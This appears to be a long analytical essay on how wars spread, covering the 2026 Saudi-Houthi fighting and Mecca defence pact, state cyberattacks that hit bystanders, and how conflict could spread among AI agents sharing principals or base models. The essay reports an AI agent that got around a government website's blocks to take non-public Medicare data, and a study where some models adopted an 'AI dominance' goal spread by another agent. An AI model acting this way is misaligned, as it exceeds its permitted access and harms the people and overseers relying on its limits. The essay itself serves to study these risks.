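The war in Yemen flared up again three days later. Yemeni government forces struck the runway at Sanaa airport to block the landing of a plane from Tehran, and the Houthis retaliated against Saudi Arabia, which backs the government. *Islamic NATO* (Belenkaya, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the plane carried Iranian commanders and missile parts, which Iran and the Houthis denied. On 20 July the Houthis announced a naval blockade of Saudi Arabia.

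Oil helped connect the two wars. The fighting with Iran had disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, so Saudi Arabia relied more on its Red Sea ports, which the Houthis could threaten. Reuters reported that Iran had asked the Houthis to be ready to close the Red Sea route if the United States struck Iranian energy plants again. This made the Houthis more valuable to Iran than they had been before February.

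| Party | How the war reached it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | Iranian strikes, then the war in Yemen | Fighting the Houthis |
| Houthis | Ties to Iran and their own war with the Saudi-backed government | Attacking Saudi Arabia and Red Sea shipping |
| Armed groups in Iraq | Ties to Iran | Had attacked Saudi Arabia from Iraqi territory |
| Hezbollah, in Lebanon | Ties to Iran and a long conflict with Israel | UN investigators had accused both it and Israel of war crimes |
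| Pakistan | Promises to defend Saudi Arabia | Troops in Saudi Arabia, but denied attacking the Houthis |
| Turkey | Promise to defend Saudi Arabia | Considering military aid, but refused to fight in Yemen |

Pakistan and Turkey both border Iran and stayed out of the first months of the war. Al Lawati explains that Pakistan has a large Shia minority and a delicate relationship with mostly Shia Iran, while Turkey shares Iran's worries about Kurdish separatism. Because the war was on their borders, both countries had a reason to keep it from growing. Pakistan stayed out despite a mutual defence pact it had signed with Saudi Arabia in September 2025.

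In early December the United States and Iran were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than at the start. The United States was blockading Iran's ports, and Iran claimed control of the Strait of Hormuz. Trump said on 1 December that he no longer needed an agreement, according to Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026). Iranian officials replied that if Iran could not export oil, nobody in the region would. International Business Times' *Iran Threatens European Countries if They are Used to Launch Strikes* (2026) reported that an Iranian commander had threatened to strike any country used to launch attacks on Iran, including "certain European countries". Hosting an ally's base can therefore be enough to put a state at risk.

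### The Mecca agreement

Saudi Arabia, Turkey and Pakistan signed a joint defence agreement in Mecca on 7 August 2026. They declared that an armed attack on any one of them would be an attack on all. Turkey has the second-largest army in NATO, and Pakistan has nuclear weapons.

The governments did not publish the treaty. Turkey's foreign minister, Hakan Fidan, compared it with Article 5 of NATO's treaty, which also leaves each member to decide what action is necessary. Belenkaya reports that Fidan said the attacked state must ask for help and specify what kind it needs. Help could begin with intelligence or ammunition and only later include troops. All three governments said the pact was defensive and aimed at no particular country.

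The attacks on Saudi Arabia continued. When a Houthi attack on a ship killed three Pakistanis, Pakistan only condemned it. In September the Houthis captured the port of Mocha and an island in the Bab al-Mandab, the strait at the southern end of the Red Sea. On 19 September Saudi forces intercepted a missile aimed at Riyadh. Xinhua's *World Insights* (2026) noted two days later that neither ally had announced any combat against the Houthis, though Fidan had offered technical help.

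In Riyadh on 5 October, the allies agreed on a "rapid deployment" of troops to Saudi Arabia, according to The Straits Times' *Turkey, Pakistan agree rapid troops deployment in Saudi Arabia amid Houthi attacks* (2026). Within two days, a Pakistani general said that Pakistani forces were already there (Watson, Saifi and Tawfeeq, *Pakistan confirms it has troops in Saudi*, 2026). A senior Pakistani officer also claimed that Pakistani jets had joined strikes in Yemen (Ben Ari, *Pakistan reportedly joins air campaign against Houthis as missiles hit Riyadh airport*, 2026), but the Pakistani government denied it. If the officer was right, Pakistan had already joined the war by Liebel's definition, which requires a battle.

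At a meeting in Islamabad on 27 November, Pakistan and Turkey again pledged to support Saudi Arabia. Turkey finished ratifying the pact the same day. Its parliament had approved it by 279 votes to 119, despite opposition warnings that it could drag Turkey into regional wars, according to The Straits Times' *Pakistan, Turkey pledge to support Saudi Arabia against Houthi attacks* (2026). Turkish officials still insisted that no Turkish troops would fight in Yemen.

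Pakistan announced on 29 November that it was sending troops to Saudi Arabia. PBS News' *Pakistan will send troops to Saudi Arabia to strengthen defenses* (2026) called this Pakistan's first known deployment under the Mecca agreement, so the Pakistani forces already there had presumably come under older arrangements. According to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Pakistan to send troops to Saudi Arabia to bolster defenses* (2026), the soldiers would serve only inside Saudi territory, and the military would not say how many were going.

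### A failed deterrent or a useful vagueness?

The pact seems to have failed to deter the Houthis. *Saudi Arabia bets on defensive alliances to deter slide into war* (Azhari, 2026) reported this view among analysts and diplomats only five days after the signing, and the later attacks on Riyadh, airports and oil plants support it.

It was, however, a hard test for any pact. The Houthis and Saudi Arabia had been exchanging fire for more than three weeks before the signing, and the Houthis described their strategy as "escalation for escalation". A promise of help can more easily deter a first attack than persuade a movement under bombardment to stop shooting back. The Houthis had also survived years of Saudi air strikes, so the threat of more may not have deterred them. Belenkaya argues that the pact was really meant to deter other regional powers, including Israel. If so, the Houthi attacks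 are weak evidence of whether it worked.

Nor can the pact take credit for the end of most direct Iranian attacks on Saudi Arabia, which came four months before the signing.

Others see the agreement's vagueness as an advantage, because it let the allies help Saudi Arabia without joining the fighting. The example from the start of this history shows how that could work. C's army would raise A's chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.6, a gain of 20 for C. C would lose 22 by fighting and 5 by breaking its promise. Suppose C could instead send air defences, at a loss of 3, and raise A's chance to 0.45, a gain of 5.

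If the treaty requires C to fight, C fights and takes a net loss of 2, because breaking its promise would be worse. Sending only air defences would mean a net loss of 3, since the penalty would still apply. If air defences satisfy the treaty, C sends them for a net gain of 2, and the war stays smaller.

But B also has to decide whether to attack. If C will fight for A, war is worth only 32 to B, less than the 45 it already holds, so B keeps the peace. If C will send only air defences, B has a 0.55 chance of winning and war is worth 55 − 8 = 47, so B attacks. The loose wording that keeps C out of the war can therefore also cause it.

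Both readings of the Mecca agreement could then be right, but the fighting began before the agreement existed, so its wording could at most have let the fighting continue. Turkey's public refusal to fight in Yemen must also have weakened any deterrent effect the pact had, as did the delay in ratifying it until late November.

Pakistan and Turkey had strong reasons to stay out of the war whatever the wording of their commitments, which weakens the case that vagueness contained it. Pakistan had not fought for Saudi Arabia in the spring, when Iran itself was attacking the kingdom and the 2025 pact was in force. The loose wording probably affected how the allies behaved more than whether they fought. It let them keep their promise by doing little, whereas Italy in 1914 had needed precise wording to get out of its promise.

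By December the vagueness had slowed the allies' involvement but not stopped it. In November the Houthis warned Pakistan against giving Saudi Arabia troops, weapons or intelligence, as Mathrubhumi's *Houthi warning to Pakistan amid Saudi war tensions* (2026) reported. Pakistan still went from condemning attacks to sending soldiers in less than four months.

Ali bin Hadi, a military observer in Aden quoted by Xinhua, argued that allies find it much harder to stay purely defensive once their own forces are attacked. Pakistan did not retaliate when three of its citizens were killed at sea, but it would find it harder to overlook the deaths of soldiers sent under a public pact. On the day Pakistan announced the deployment, the Houthis accused Saudi Arabia of attacking the port of Ras Isa and threatened every Saudi port on the Red Sea, according to Ya Libnan's *Pakistan deployed troops to Saudi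 Arabia* (2026).

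## State cyberattacks that hit third parties: NotPetya and after

Cyberattacks can do serious damage in countries outside a war, but none is known to have brought a new state into one, as Iranian missiles did with Saudi Arabia, which had tried to stay out. The most destructive so far was NotPetya, a program that Russian military intelligence released in Ukraine on 27 June 2017, three years into Ukraine's fight against Russian-backed forces in the east. It disabled computers in at least 64 countries, but no other government joined the fighting.

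### How NotPetya reached the rest of the world

One of the most detailed public accounts of the NotPetya attack is in an insurance ruling, *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, 2023). Companies operating in Ukraine used an accounting program called M.E.Doc to send tax and invoice data to the government. By April 2017 the attackers had broken into the developer's systems, and they hid a backdoor in the program's routine updates. The American drug company Merck received these updates through a server in Ukraine that automatically checked for new versions.

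NotPetya then spread through each company's own network, copying itself to other computers without anyone opening a file. It did this partly by using a flaw in Microsoft software. The Council on Foreign Relations (2018) notes that the flaw had become public through a leak of US National Security Agency tools, and puts the number of infected computers at about 200,000. NotPetya scrambled the files on each computer and displayed a ransom demand, though most victims could not recover their data. At Merck, it infected about 10,000 machines in 90 seconds and eventually more than 40,000.

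A company with only one office in Ukraine could therefore lose computers on several continents. Each connected computer can receive a complete copy of a destructive program, whereas banks that share a bad loan each bear only part of the loss. Extra connections therefore make this kind of network more dangerous unless something blocks the program from spreading.

NotPetya cost the shipping company Maersk about $300 million and closed ports around the world, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). Merck claimed more than $1.4 billion from its insurers, as the law firm K&L Gates reported in *After Important Cyber Insurance Victory for Policyholders* (2023). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*, an October 2020 press release, puts the combined losses of a Pennsylvania hospital group, FedEx's subsidiary TNT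 Express and a large American drug manufacturer at nearly $1 billion. If the manufacturer was Merck, its insurance claim alone exceeded that total, so the two figures must count different things.

The total is also uncertain. The White House said publicly only that the attack had caused "billions of dollars in damage". Tom Bossert, who was the president's homeland security adviser at the time of the attack, later put it at more than $10 billion, and CyberScoop's *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks* gives that figure as the upper end of the estimates. Axios quotes the security company ESET as saying that 80 percent of the damage was in Ukraine. Eighty percent of $10 billion would be $8 billion, or roughly 7 percent of Ukraine's yearly output, so ESET's figure more likely describes the share of infections.

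### Why the war did not spread with the damage

Ukraine blamed Russia for NotPetya within days. Britain did not do so publicly until 15 February 2018, nearly eight months after the attack, and the White House followed a few hours later. It promised "international consequences", but an official refused to say what they would be, according to Government Executive's *White House Threatens 'Consequences' for 2017 Russian Cyberattack* (2018). The other governments that blamed Russia did not threaten any. The United States imposed sanctions on Russian military intelligence in March 2018, partly over NotPetya, and the European Union did so in 2020. American prosecutors charged six Russian officers in October 2020.

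The delay probably helped keep the response mild. By February the companies had rebuilt their networks and the attack was over, so a military response would have looked like revenge instead of self-defence. But the delay cannot fully explain the mild response, because the governments were free to retaliate once they were sure, and they chose sanctions.

The absence of deaths seems more important. The New Jersey court found no evidence that NotPetya had injured or killed anyone, though this was partly luck. The Pennsylvania hospital group lost the computers it used for surgery, radiology and heart patients for about a week, and the Justice Department called the loss a threat to public health.

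Russia also appears not to have intended most of the foreign damage. NotPetya infected Rosneft, Russia's largest oil producer, as well as a Russian bank and a steel company, which the attackers can hardly have wanted. But they were at least reckless, because they chose software that foreign companies in Ukraine used and could collect information from infected systems for weeks before the attack. They may have accepted the foreign losses, or even welcomed them as a warning against doing business in Ukraine.

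No agreed rule required governments to treat the attack as war. The United Nations Charter permits self-defence against an "armed attack" but does not say whether a cyberattack can be one. Many lawyers compare a cyberattack's effects with those of ordinary weapons, which leaves it unclear whether purely economic damage counts. NATO had said in 2014 that it could invoke its promise of mutual defence in response to a cyberattack, but that it would decide case by case. This left its members free to do little, though a government that wanted to fight could have argued that billions of dollars in damage justified doing so.

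The simplest explanation is that entering the war would not have repaired the damage. In the example at the start of this history, C could gain 20 by joining A's war but would lose 22 by fighting, so without a treaty it stayed out. Suppose C now loses 10 to a stray cyberattack. That loss doesn't affect its decision, because fighting would not recover it. C has more reason to join only if it expects more attacks and thinks fighting would prevent some of them. If joining would save C another 5, the benefit rises to 25 and C goes to war. But fighting Russia, a nuclear power with skilled hackers, would probably have brought more cyberattacks.

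### Was it war? The insurance cases

Insurers had to answer this question sooner than governments, because property policies have long excluded damage from war. Merck's 26 policies excluded loss from "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents. Most of its insurers refused to pay, and eight were still disputing about $699 million by the time of the appeal.

The insurers argued that "hostile" covered any government act that showed ill will. In May 2023 the Appellate Division ruled that the exclusion required military action, and that an attack on a civilian accounting company and its civilian customers did not qualify. In earlier cases, the loss counted as war damage when a military flare drifted onto a milk-processing plant near Saigon and burned it down, but not when two cargo ships in a wartime convoy collided because of bad navigation. The judges thought NotPetya was closer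 to the collision.

That comparison is open to doubt. Like NotPetya, the flare hit a civilian bystander by accident, and it counted because soldiers had dropped it during military operations. Russian military officers released NotPetya, and the White House described it as part of Russia's continuing effort to destabilize Ukraine. The court nevertheless placed the attack "wholly outside the context of any armed conflict".

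The ruling makes more sense as a decision about a contract. Under New Jersey law, the judges had to read exclusions narrowly and settle doubts in the customer's favour, and the insurers had kept the old wording despite knowing about state cyberattacks. The court did not need to decide whether Russia was responsible, and it declined to say which cyberattacks would count as warlike. Merck settled with the remaining insurers in January 2024, before the state's supreme court could hear the case. The food company Mondelez had also sued its insurer, Zurich, for refusing to pay for NotPetya losses, but they settled in 2022 without a ruling.

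Insurers have since rewritten their exclusions. One of the newer model clauses, LMA5567, excludes cyberattacks that seriously disrupt a state's essential services but still covers computers outside that state. This exception would help a company like Merck, but it does not apply if the attack was part of a war, so insurers and policyholders could again dispute whether an attack counts as war. Insurers also still need to know who was responsible, and Rosanes (2026), in *Iran hacking charges put cyber war exclusions back in focus*, reports that claims stall when attribution is slow.

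### Viasat, 2022

On 24 February 2022, as Russia began its full invasion of Ukraine, hackers attacked the American satellite company Viasat. They entered the part of its KA-SAT network that managed customers' equipment and sent commands that disabled customers' modems. American and European officials said the aim was to stop Ukraine's government and armed forces from communicating, according to The Record.

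Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) says that the attack affected several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. In Germany, the manufacturer Enercon lost its remote connection to wind turbines. The Record says that 5,800 turbines malfunctioned, but Enercon told The Stack only that it could not monitor or control them remotely.

The Viasat attack exposed only customers on one section of one network, and its commands did not copy themselves from one company to another. This limited its damage in a way that NotPetya's was not. Bystanders were still hit in both attacks because they shared a supplier with the target, much as AI agents may share a model.

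The European Union, Britain and the United States blamed Russia on 10 May, 75 days after the attack. By then they were already sending weapons to Ukraine and imposing sanctions on Russia, and had decided against sending troops. The case is therefore a weak test of whether spillover can bring a state into a war, because governments that had decided not to send troops in response to the invasion were very unlikely to send them over a few thousand disconnected turbines.

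*Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)* (CCDCOE), an entry in a legal database run by a NATO-affiliated research centre, links the attack to the question of when a cyber operation can trigger the law of armed conflict. The answer made little difference between Russia and Ukraine, since Russian troops crossed the border the same morning, but it would have mattered much more for Germany, where the attack was the only harm Russia had done that day.

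### The supermarket attacks of 2026

On the night of 11–12 October 2026, hackers took control of refrigeration systems in hundreds of French supermarkets. They started continuous defrosting and set the target temperature to 50°C, which caused losses of several million euros, according to Xinhua's *French FM blames Iran's IRGC for supermarket cyberattack* (2026). A second wave on 1–2 November hit shops in Belgium, Sweden, Ireland and four other countries. DomainTools Investigations' *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (2026) reports that someone had also tampered with cold storage at three sites of the French blood service.

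Many people first suspected Russia. On 5 November the security analyst David Cattler (2026), in *Supermarket Attacks*, called this a reasonable line of inquiry but noted that nobody had published evidence. The Kremlin denied involvement (Kitson, 2026, *Russia denies involvement in cyberattacks on European supermarkets*). On 9 November France blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guards for the October attack. If a government had retaliated against Russia the week before, it might have punished the wrong country.

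Prosecutors' public evidence includes the use of Farsi and of internet addresses linked to devices in Iran. Hackers can fake such traces. Russian officers from the unit that released NotPetya made the program they used against the 2018 Winter Olympics look North Korean. France may well have stronger evidence that it has not published. Its accusation covers only the October attack, so it does not settle who was behind the November wave.

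If France is right that Iran was behind the cyberattacks on fridges, they were deliberate sabotage of a country outside the war with Iran, which makes them a harder case than NotPetya. They were the first cyber sabotage on this scale in France, according to Al-Monitor's *France says Iran behind 'unprecedented' cyberattacks on fridges* (2026). France still responded by summoning the Iranian ambassador, opening a criminal investigation and seeking European sanctions.

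| Attack | How it reached so many victims | Days until western governments named a state | Public response |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, June 2017 | A software update, then copying itself between computers | 233 | Sanctions, criminal charges |
| Viasat, February 2022 | Commands to modems on one network | 75 | Condemnation, sanctions |
| French supermarkets, October 2026 | Refrigeration systems that hackers could control remotely | 28 | Protest, criminal investigation, request for sanctions |

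The delay in attribution fell by almost nine-tenths between 2017 and 2026, yet the response hardly changed, which suggests slow attribution matters less than people often suppose. But the damage also fell, from billions of dollars to millions of euros, so nobody has yet seen how governments would respond to a large attack whose source they knew at once.

Counting every country hit by a cyberattack as a party to a conflict exaggerates how far such conflicts have spread, just as counting one war as many does. In *Map shows countries hit by cyberattacks this month*, Trapnell (2026) found incidents in more than 40 countries that November. Thomas Whipp, one of the experts interviewed, said most of the map came from two campaigns, each of which spread through a single type of supplier. In one, attackers put malicious code into software from Optimizely, whose customers run websites worldwide.

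### What could bring a new state in

German submarine attacks that harmed neutrals helped bring the United States into the First World War in 1917. Unlike NotPetya, those attacks killed people, Germany announced them openly, and they were certain to continue unless stopped. But Norway stayed neutral despite heavy and repeated harm from the same campaign, so such harm does not always bring in a state that can do little about it.

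The most likely change in such attacks is that they will cause deaths. Security specialists told Trapnell that attackers are moving from stealing data to shutting down systems, and one gave the example of a water plant. A program that spread as widely as NotPetya and disabled hospitals or water supplies would probably kill people in several countries at once, whether or not its makers intended it.

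Repeated attacks could also matter, because they would give a government something to gain by acting. *Russia's Escalating Hybrid Attacks Put Europeans in a Bind* (Eglitis and Seputyte, 2026) describes a growing Russian campaign of hostile acts short of open war against countries that arm and finance Ukraine, and reports that Europe has no plan for responding. Many small attacks might eventually provoke a government that had tolerated each one, but the government might also get used to them.

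A clearer threshold, such as a NATO promise to treat any cyberattack above a certain level of damage as an armed attack, might deter deliberate sabotage. But it could not deter an attacker who misjudged how far a program would spread, and NATO members would then have to fight over an accident or break their promise. Automatic retaliation would make this worse, because governments would lose the time they now use to find out who was responsible and whether the attacker intended the damage.

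A state might also enter a war unnoticed. Al-Monitor's *France vows tough response to freezer cyberattack blamed on Iran* (2026) reports the French foreign minister as saying that France ruled nothing out, including measures it might not disclose. Secret cyberattacks cost much less than sending troops, so a government that would never join a war openly might still retaliate with one. If its opponent struck back, the two could be in conflict for years without that conflict appearing in lists of wars.

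## Shared owners and shared models as channels of conflict among AI agents

NotPetya reached companies far from the war in Ukraine because they used the same software as its targets. AI agents can have similar hidden links. An AI agent is a program that uses a trained AI model, called its base model, to carry out tasks such as buying goods or writing software with little supervision. Many agents may run on the same base model. An agent's principal is the person, company or state it acts for. Two agents that have never dealt with each other can still share a principal or a base model, and a conflict could spread from one to the other through either link.

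The idea that conflict could spread among AI systems is still largely untested. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) conjectures that the first system to start a confrontation could force others to react.

### Why many agents run on a few models

Few companies can afford to train a leading model. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a small number of similar models are therefore likely to power many of the world's agents. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 leading agents and found that nearly all relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. Apart from those three companies, only Chinese developers ran models of their own.

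Spending is similarly concentrated. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic receives 55 percent of what businesses spend on building with AI models, OpenAI 31 percent and Google 9 percent. (Menlo invests in Anthropic.) If agents were divided in the same proportions, two chosen at random would use the same company's models about 41 percent of the time (0.55² + 0.31² + 0.09²). They would use the same model less often, since each company sells several.

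A survey from August 2026 found a different ranking. Of 162 businesses that named a main platform for their agents, 33 percent chose OpenAI's, 24 percent Google's and 11 percent Anthropic's (Marshall 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). The survey covered the software that businesses use to build and run agents, which can come from a different company than the underlying model. On either measure, three companies supply most of the market.

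### How a shared principal can widen a dispute

Suppose two companies each run ten agents that trade with the other company's agents, and one pair disagrees about a payment. If one company tells all its agents to stop paying the other, and the other does the same, the dispute spreads from one pair of agents to all 100 pairs. States at war behave similarly. Britain declared war on Germany over Belgium, and their forces were soon also fighting in Africa and the Pacific. The claim that companies would retaliate through all their agents rests on this analogy, not on experiments.

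Two disputes in 2026 show parts of the process. In the first, an OpenAI agent got around the blocks on an Australian government website and obtained unpublished data about Medicare, the public health insurance system. Australia's prime minister raised "extreme concern" with OpenAI's chief executive and ordered an investigation, according to Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026). One agent's conduct on a single task had led to a dispute between a government and a company, which they handled by ordinary means. The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reported that OpenAI had apologised and would set up an Australian task force to prevent further attacks.

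In the second dispute, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over an agent that logs in to customers' Amazon accounts and places orders for them. According to InternetUA's *Компанія Amazon програла у суді справу про заборону інструментів ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters story, a court temporarily barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon in March, and an appeals court lifted the ban on 4 August. While in force, the ban affected many agents at once, including those of customers who had no quarrel with Amazon.

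The appeals court held that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's site through the agent (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). If other courts agree, a company will find it harder to treat all of one developer's agents as a single opponent.

### How a shared principal can end a dispute

A principal can also order all its agents to stop. *MPAC* (2026), which proposes rules for agents that work together, points out that a single principal can settle any conflict among its own agents by decree. Agents with different principals have no shared authority above them, so their principals have to agree, follow a procedure they accepted in advance, or find an arbiter.

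Stopping the agents is not always easy. Staufer and colleagues found instructions for pausing or stopping 20 of the 30 agents they studied. Four others could act on their own but had no documented way to stop them. Some business platforms could only stop every agent at once, and a company might hesitate to halt all its automated work because of a conflict involving one agent.

Whether involving the principals helps depends on how often they retaliate. Suppose a dispute stays with one pair of agents if the principals leave it alone. If they step in, they either settle it or, with probability r, retaliate through all their agents and bring 100 pairs into conflict. Stepping in then lowers the expected number of pairs in conflict only if 100r is less than 1, which means the principals retaliate in fewer than one in a hundred of the disputes they enter. Companies that need each other's business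 may well be that restrained, but two governments in a crisis might not be.

### When many agents make the same mistake

A shared base model could spread a conflict without any order from a principal, because many agents may misread the same event in the same way. Suppose 20 agents watch for attacks, and each has a 1 percent chance of mistaking a particular harmless act for one. If their errors are independent, the chance that exactly five are wrong is

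15,504 × 0.01⁵ × 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 0.0000013

where 15,504 is the number of ways to choose five agents from 20. Including the cases with more than five brings the chance to about 1 in 700,000. If all 20 agents always make the same judgement, it is 1 in 100.

The table also includes an intermediate case, where there is a 40 percent chance that all the agents share one judgement and otherwise they judge independently. This gives a correlation of 0.4 between any two agents' errors, where 0 means no connection and 1 means they always err together.

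| Agents that see an attack | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.4 | All err together |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 18% | 11% | 1% |
| At least 2 | 1.7% | 1.4% | 1% |
| At least 3 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% |
| At least 5 | 0.00014% | 0.4% | 1% |

The average number of mistakes is the same in every column. A shared model makes false alarms rarer but larger, much as dense lending between banks makes failures rarer but larger. If one mistaken agent is enough to start a conflict, 20 agents that always agree are about 18 times less likely to start one than 20 independent agents, but they are more likely to start one if it takes three or more mistaken agents.

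The very low figure for independent errors is also sensitive to small correlations. In the same model, a correlation of only 0.01 raises the chance that at least five agents are wrong to about 1 in 10,000, roughly 70 times the figure for independent errors.

### How far the errors of real models coincide

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, when random choice would give 33 percent. In another set of 349 models, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company agreed only two to seven percentage points more often. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, so better models may make fewer mistakes but have a larger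 proportion of them in common.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more agreement. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent.

Both studies also measured whether models give the same wrong answer when they are wrong. Part of this agreement would probably appear among people too, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. For false alarms, how often the models are wrong at the same time matters more.

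Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured this directly. The correlation between errors was 0.68 for agents on the same model and 0.40 for agents on different models. They calculated how many independent forecasters N agents are worth with the formula

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation. Ten agents on the same model were worth about 1.4 independent ones, and ten on different models about 2.2. Raising the number of agents on one model from five to 40 did not make the group more accurate. The agents also tended to be all right or all wrong on a question, as in the last column of the table.

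These correlations would make a second opinion much less useful. Suppose an agent has to check with another before treating an act as an attack, and each is wrong 1 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong once in 10,000 cases. If their errors have a correlation of 0.40, both are wrong about once in 250 cases. At 0.68 it is about once in 150, which is not much better than the once in 100 for a single agent.

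The experiments show that models' errors on exam questions are far from independent, but we can only infer that the same holds for mistaken attacks. Begin and colleagues mostly tested small models on questions chosen because people often get them wrong, and the models failed about three times in ten. We can't use these figures to estimate how closely rare false alarms would coincide in a conflict.

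Using several suppliers should help, but less than one might expect. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cautions that the number of companies or model families in a system can overstate how varied its models are. According to *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026), agents on different models can still make the same error if they rely on the same data or tools. The problem predates AI agents. The computer scientists Knight and Leveson found that programs written separately for the same task failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) notes.

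Begin and colleagues also found that giving agents on the same model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, cut the correlation of their errors from 0.60 to 0.44 without making them less accurate. Assigning roles is also cheaper than buying a second model.

### Behaviour that spreads from agent to agent

Agents can also influence one another through the messages and files they exchange. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how one agent may accept another's mistake and pass it on. An agent is less likely to notice the mistake if it runs on the same model as the agent that made it.

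*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* reports an experiment in which a model repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. At first, a model reading the articles could answer about 96 percent of factual questions about them, but by the eighth rewrite it could answer fewer than 60 percent. An account of a minor incident might become similarly distorted as it passed between agents, though the experiment used a model that is now several years old. The report also describes a simulation with up to a million agents in which harmful content spread from one agent to the whole network. The number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of affected agents doubled at each step, for example, 20 steps would be enough to reach a million.

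Newer models seem harder to influence. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied teams of six agents working on a software project, one of which tried to spread an unusual belief or goal to the others. Harmless ideas, such as a devotion to whales, spread more easily than harmful ones. Some models adopted the goal of AI dominance over people, while others, including recent versions of GPT and Claude, did not. (Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.) Ideas also spread much less when the agent spreading them could directly reach only one other. A short warning in the agents' instructions protected them almost completely, and the researchers judged the risk "real but currently limited".

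These results suggest that agents sharing a base model could all reject a harmful idea or all accept it, depending on how susceptible the model is. Cooperative behaviour can spread too, although *You Only Align Once* (2026) notes that such cooperation is often fragile and depends on the model. None of this is direct evidence about conflict, because the agents in Papadopoulos and colleagues' study were teammates on one project, not rivals working for different principals.

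### When similar agents settle

Two agents running on the same model may find it easier to cooperate because each can expect the other to decide as it does. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

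In a common textbook version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose the other player will make the same choice as you with probability s. Cooperating is then worth 3s on average, and defecting is worth s + 5(1 − s), or 5 − 4s. Cooperating is better if s is above 5/7, or about 71 percent.

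Many philosophers reject this reasoning because your choice does not cause the other player's. They hold that you should ignore the correlation and defect. Others reply that it makes no sense to treat the decisions of two copies of the same program as separate.

Kundu and colleagues told nine models how similar the other player was to them, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. Six always defected at 0 percent, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent, and always cooperated at 100 percent. A GPT model defected at every level. A Claude model cooperated 70 percent of the time when told the similarity was 80 percent, but stopped cooperating at higher levels. An older GPT model chose roughly at random.

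The experiment is good evidence that some models cooperate with players they are told are similar, but weaker evidence that similar agents would keep the peace. The researchers supplied the similarity score, and two of the models responded even to scores that were pure noise. Cooperation also became much harder with more than two players, as there are in a conflict that is spreading. Two agents that share a model can still have principals with opposed aims, and similarity does not help when one of them has to give way, because agents that always make the same choice may both refuse.

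A shared model might also prevent some conflicts by giving both sides the same estimate of what a third party will do. In the dispute between A and B from the start of this history, war became unavoidable because A was sure that C would fight, B was sure that it would not, and each therefore demanded 52 of the 100. If both instead believe that C will fight with probability q, war is worth 32 + 20q to A and 52 − 20q to B. These add up to 84 whatever q is, which leaves 16 to divide by agreement. This holds even if the shared belief is wrong, so a shared error that is dangerous when agents are watching for attacks can be harmless when they are bargaining.

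This argument rests on the theory of wars between states and requires both agents to have the same facts. But their principals may give them different information and tell them to keep it secret. A shared model can remove disagreements that come from judging the same evidence differently, but not those caused by private information, which Fearon considered one of the main causes of war.

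## Automatic defence agreements between AI agents and the speed of escalation

Defence treaties between states usually let each government decide what to do. Article 5 of NATO's founding treaty treats an armed attack on one member in Europe or North America as an attack on all, but requires the others to take only "such action as it deems necessary". The think tank CEPA notes that the members must also agree that an armed attack has happened. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, they did not confirm that Article 5 applied until 4 October, according to the encyclopedia article *NATO Article 5*.

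An agreement between AI agents could remove these decisions. Suppose several companies or governments run agents that watch their networks for attacks, and program them to strike back at anyone who attacks a partner. This commitment would be an automatic trigger, meaning that a system carries it out when a condition is met, without a new decision by its principal. The idea is still largely hypothetical. France and Russia had a similar commitment in their mobilization clause, but in 1914 both governments ignored it for days, whereas a program would have carried it out at once.

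### What a promise gains when nobody can withdraw it

The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a threat is more credible if those who make it limit their own freedom to back down (Payne 2026, *AI Arms and Influence*). Such a commitment deters the other side only if they know about it beforehand. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggest that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because people have less control over them.

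In the dispute between A and B, war is worth 52 − 20q to B, where q is how likely B thinks C is to fight for A. B already holds 45, so it keeps the peace if q is above 0.35. An automatic trigger that B knows about raises q almost to 1. But allies have historically kept about two-thirds of their promises, and a promise that reliable would already deter B. Automation makes a difference when the promise is very doubtful or the attacker is very dissatisfied. For example, if B held only 35, it would attack unless q were above 0.85.

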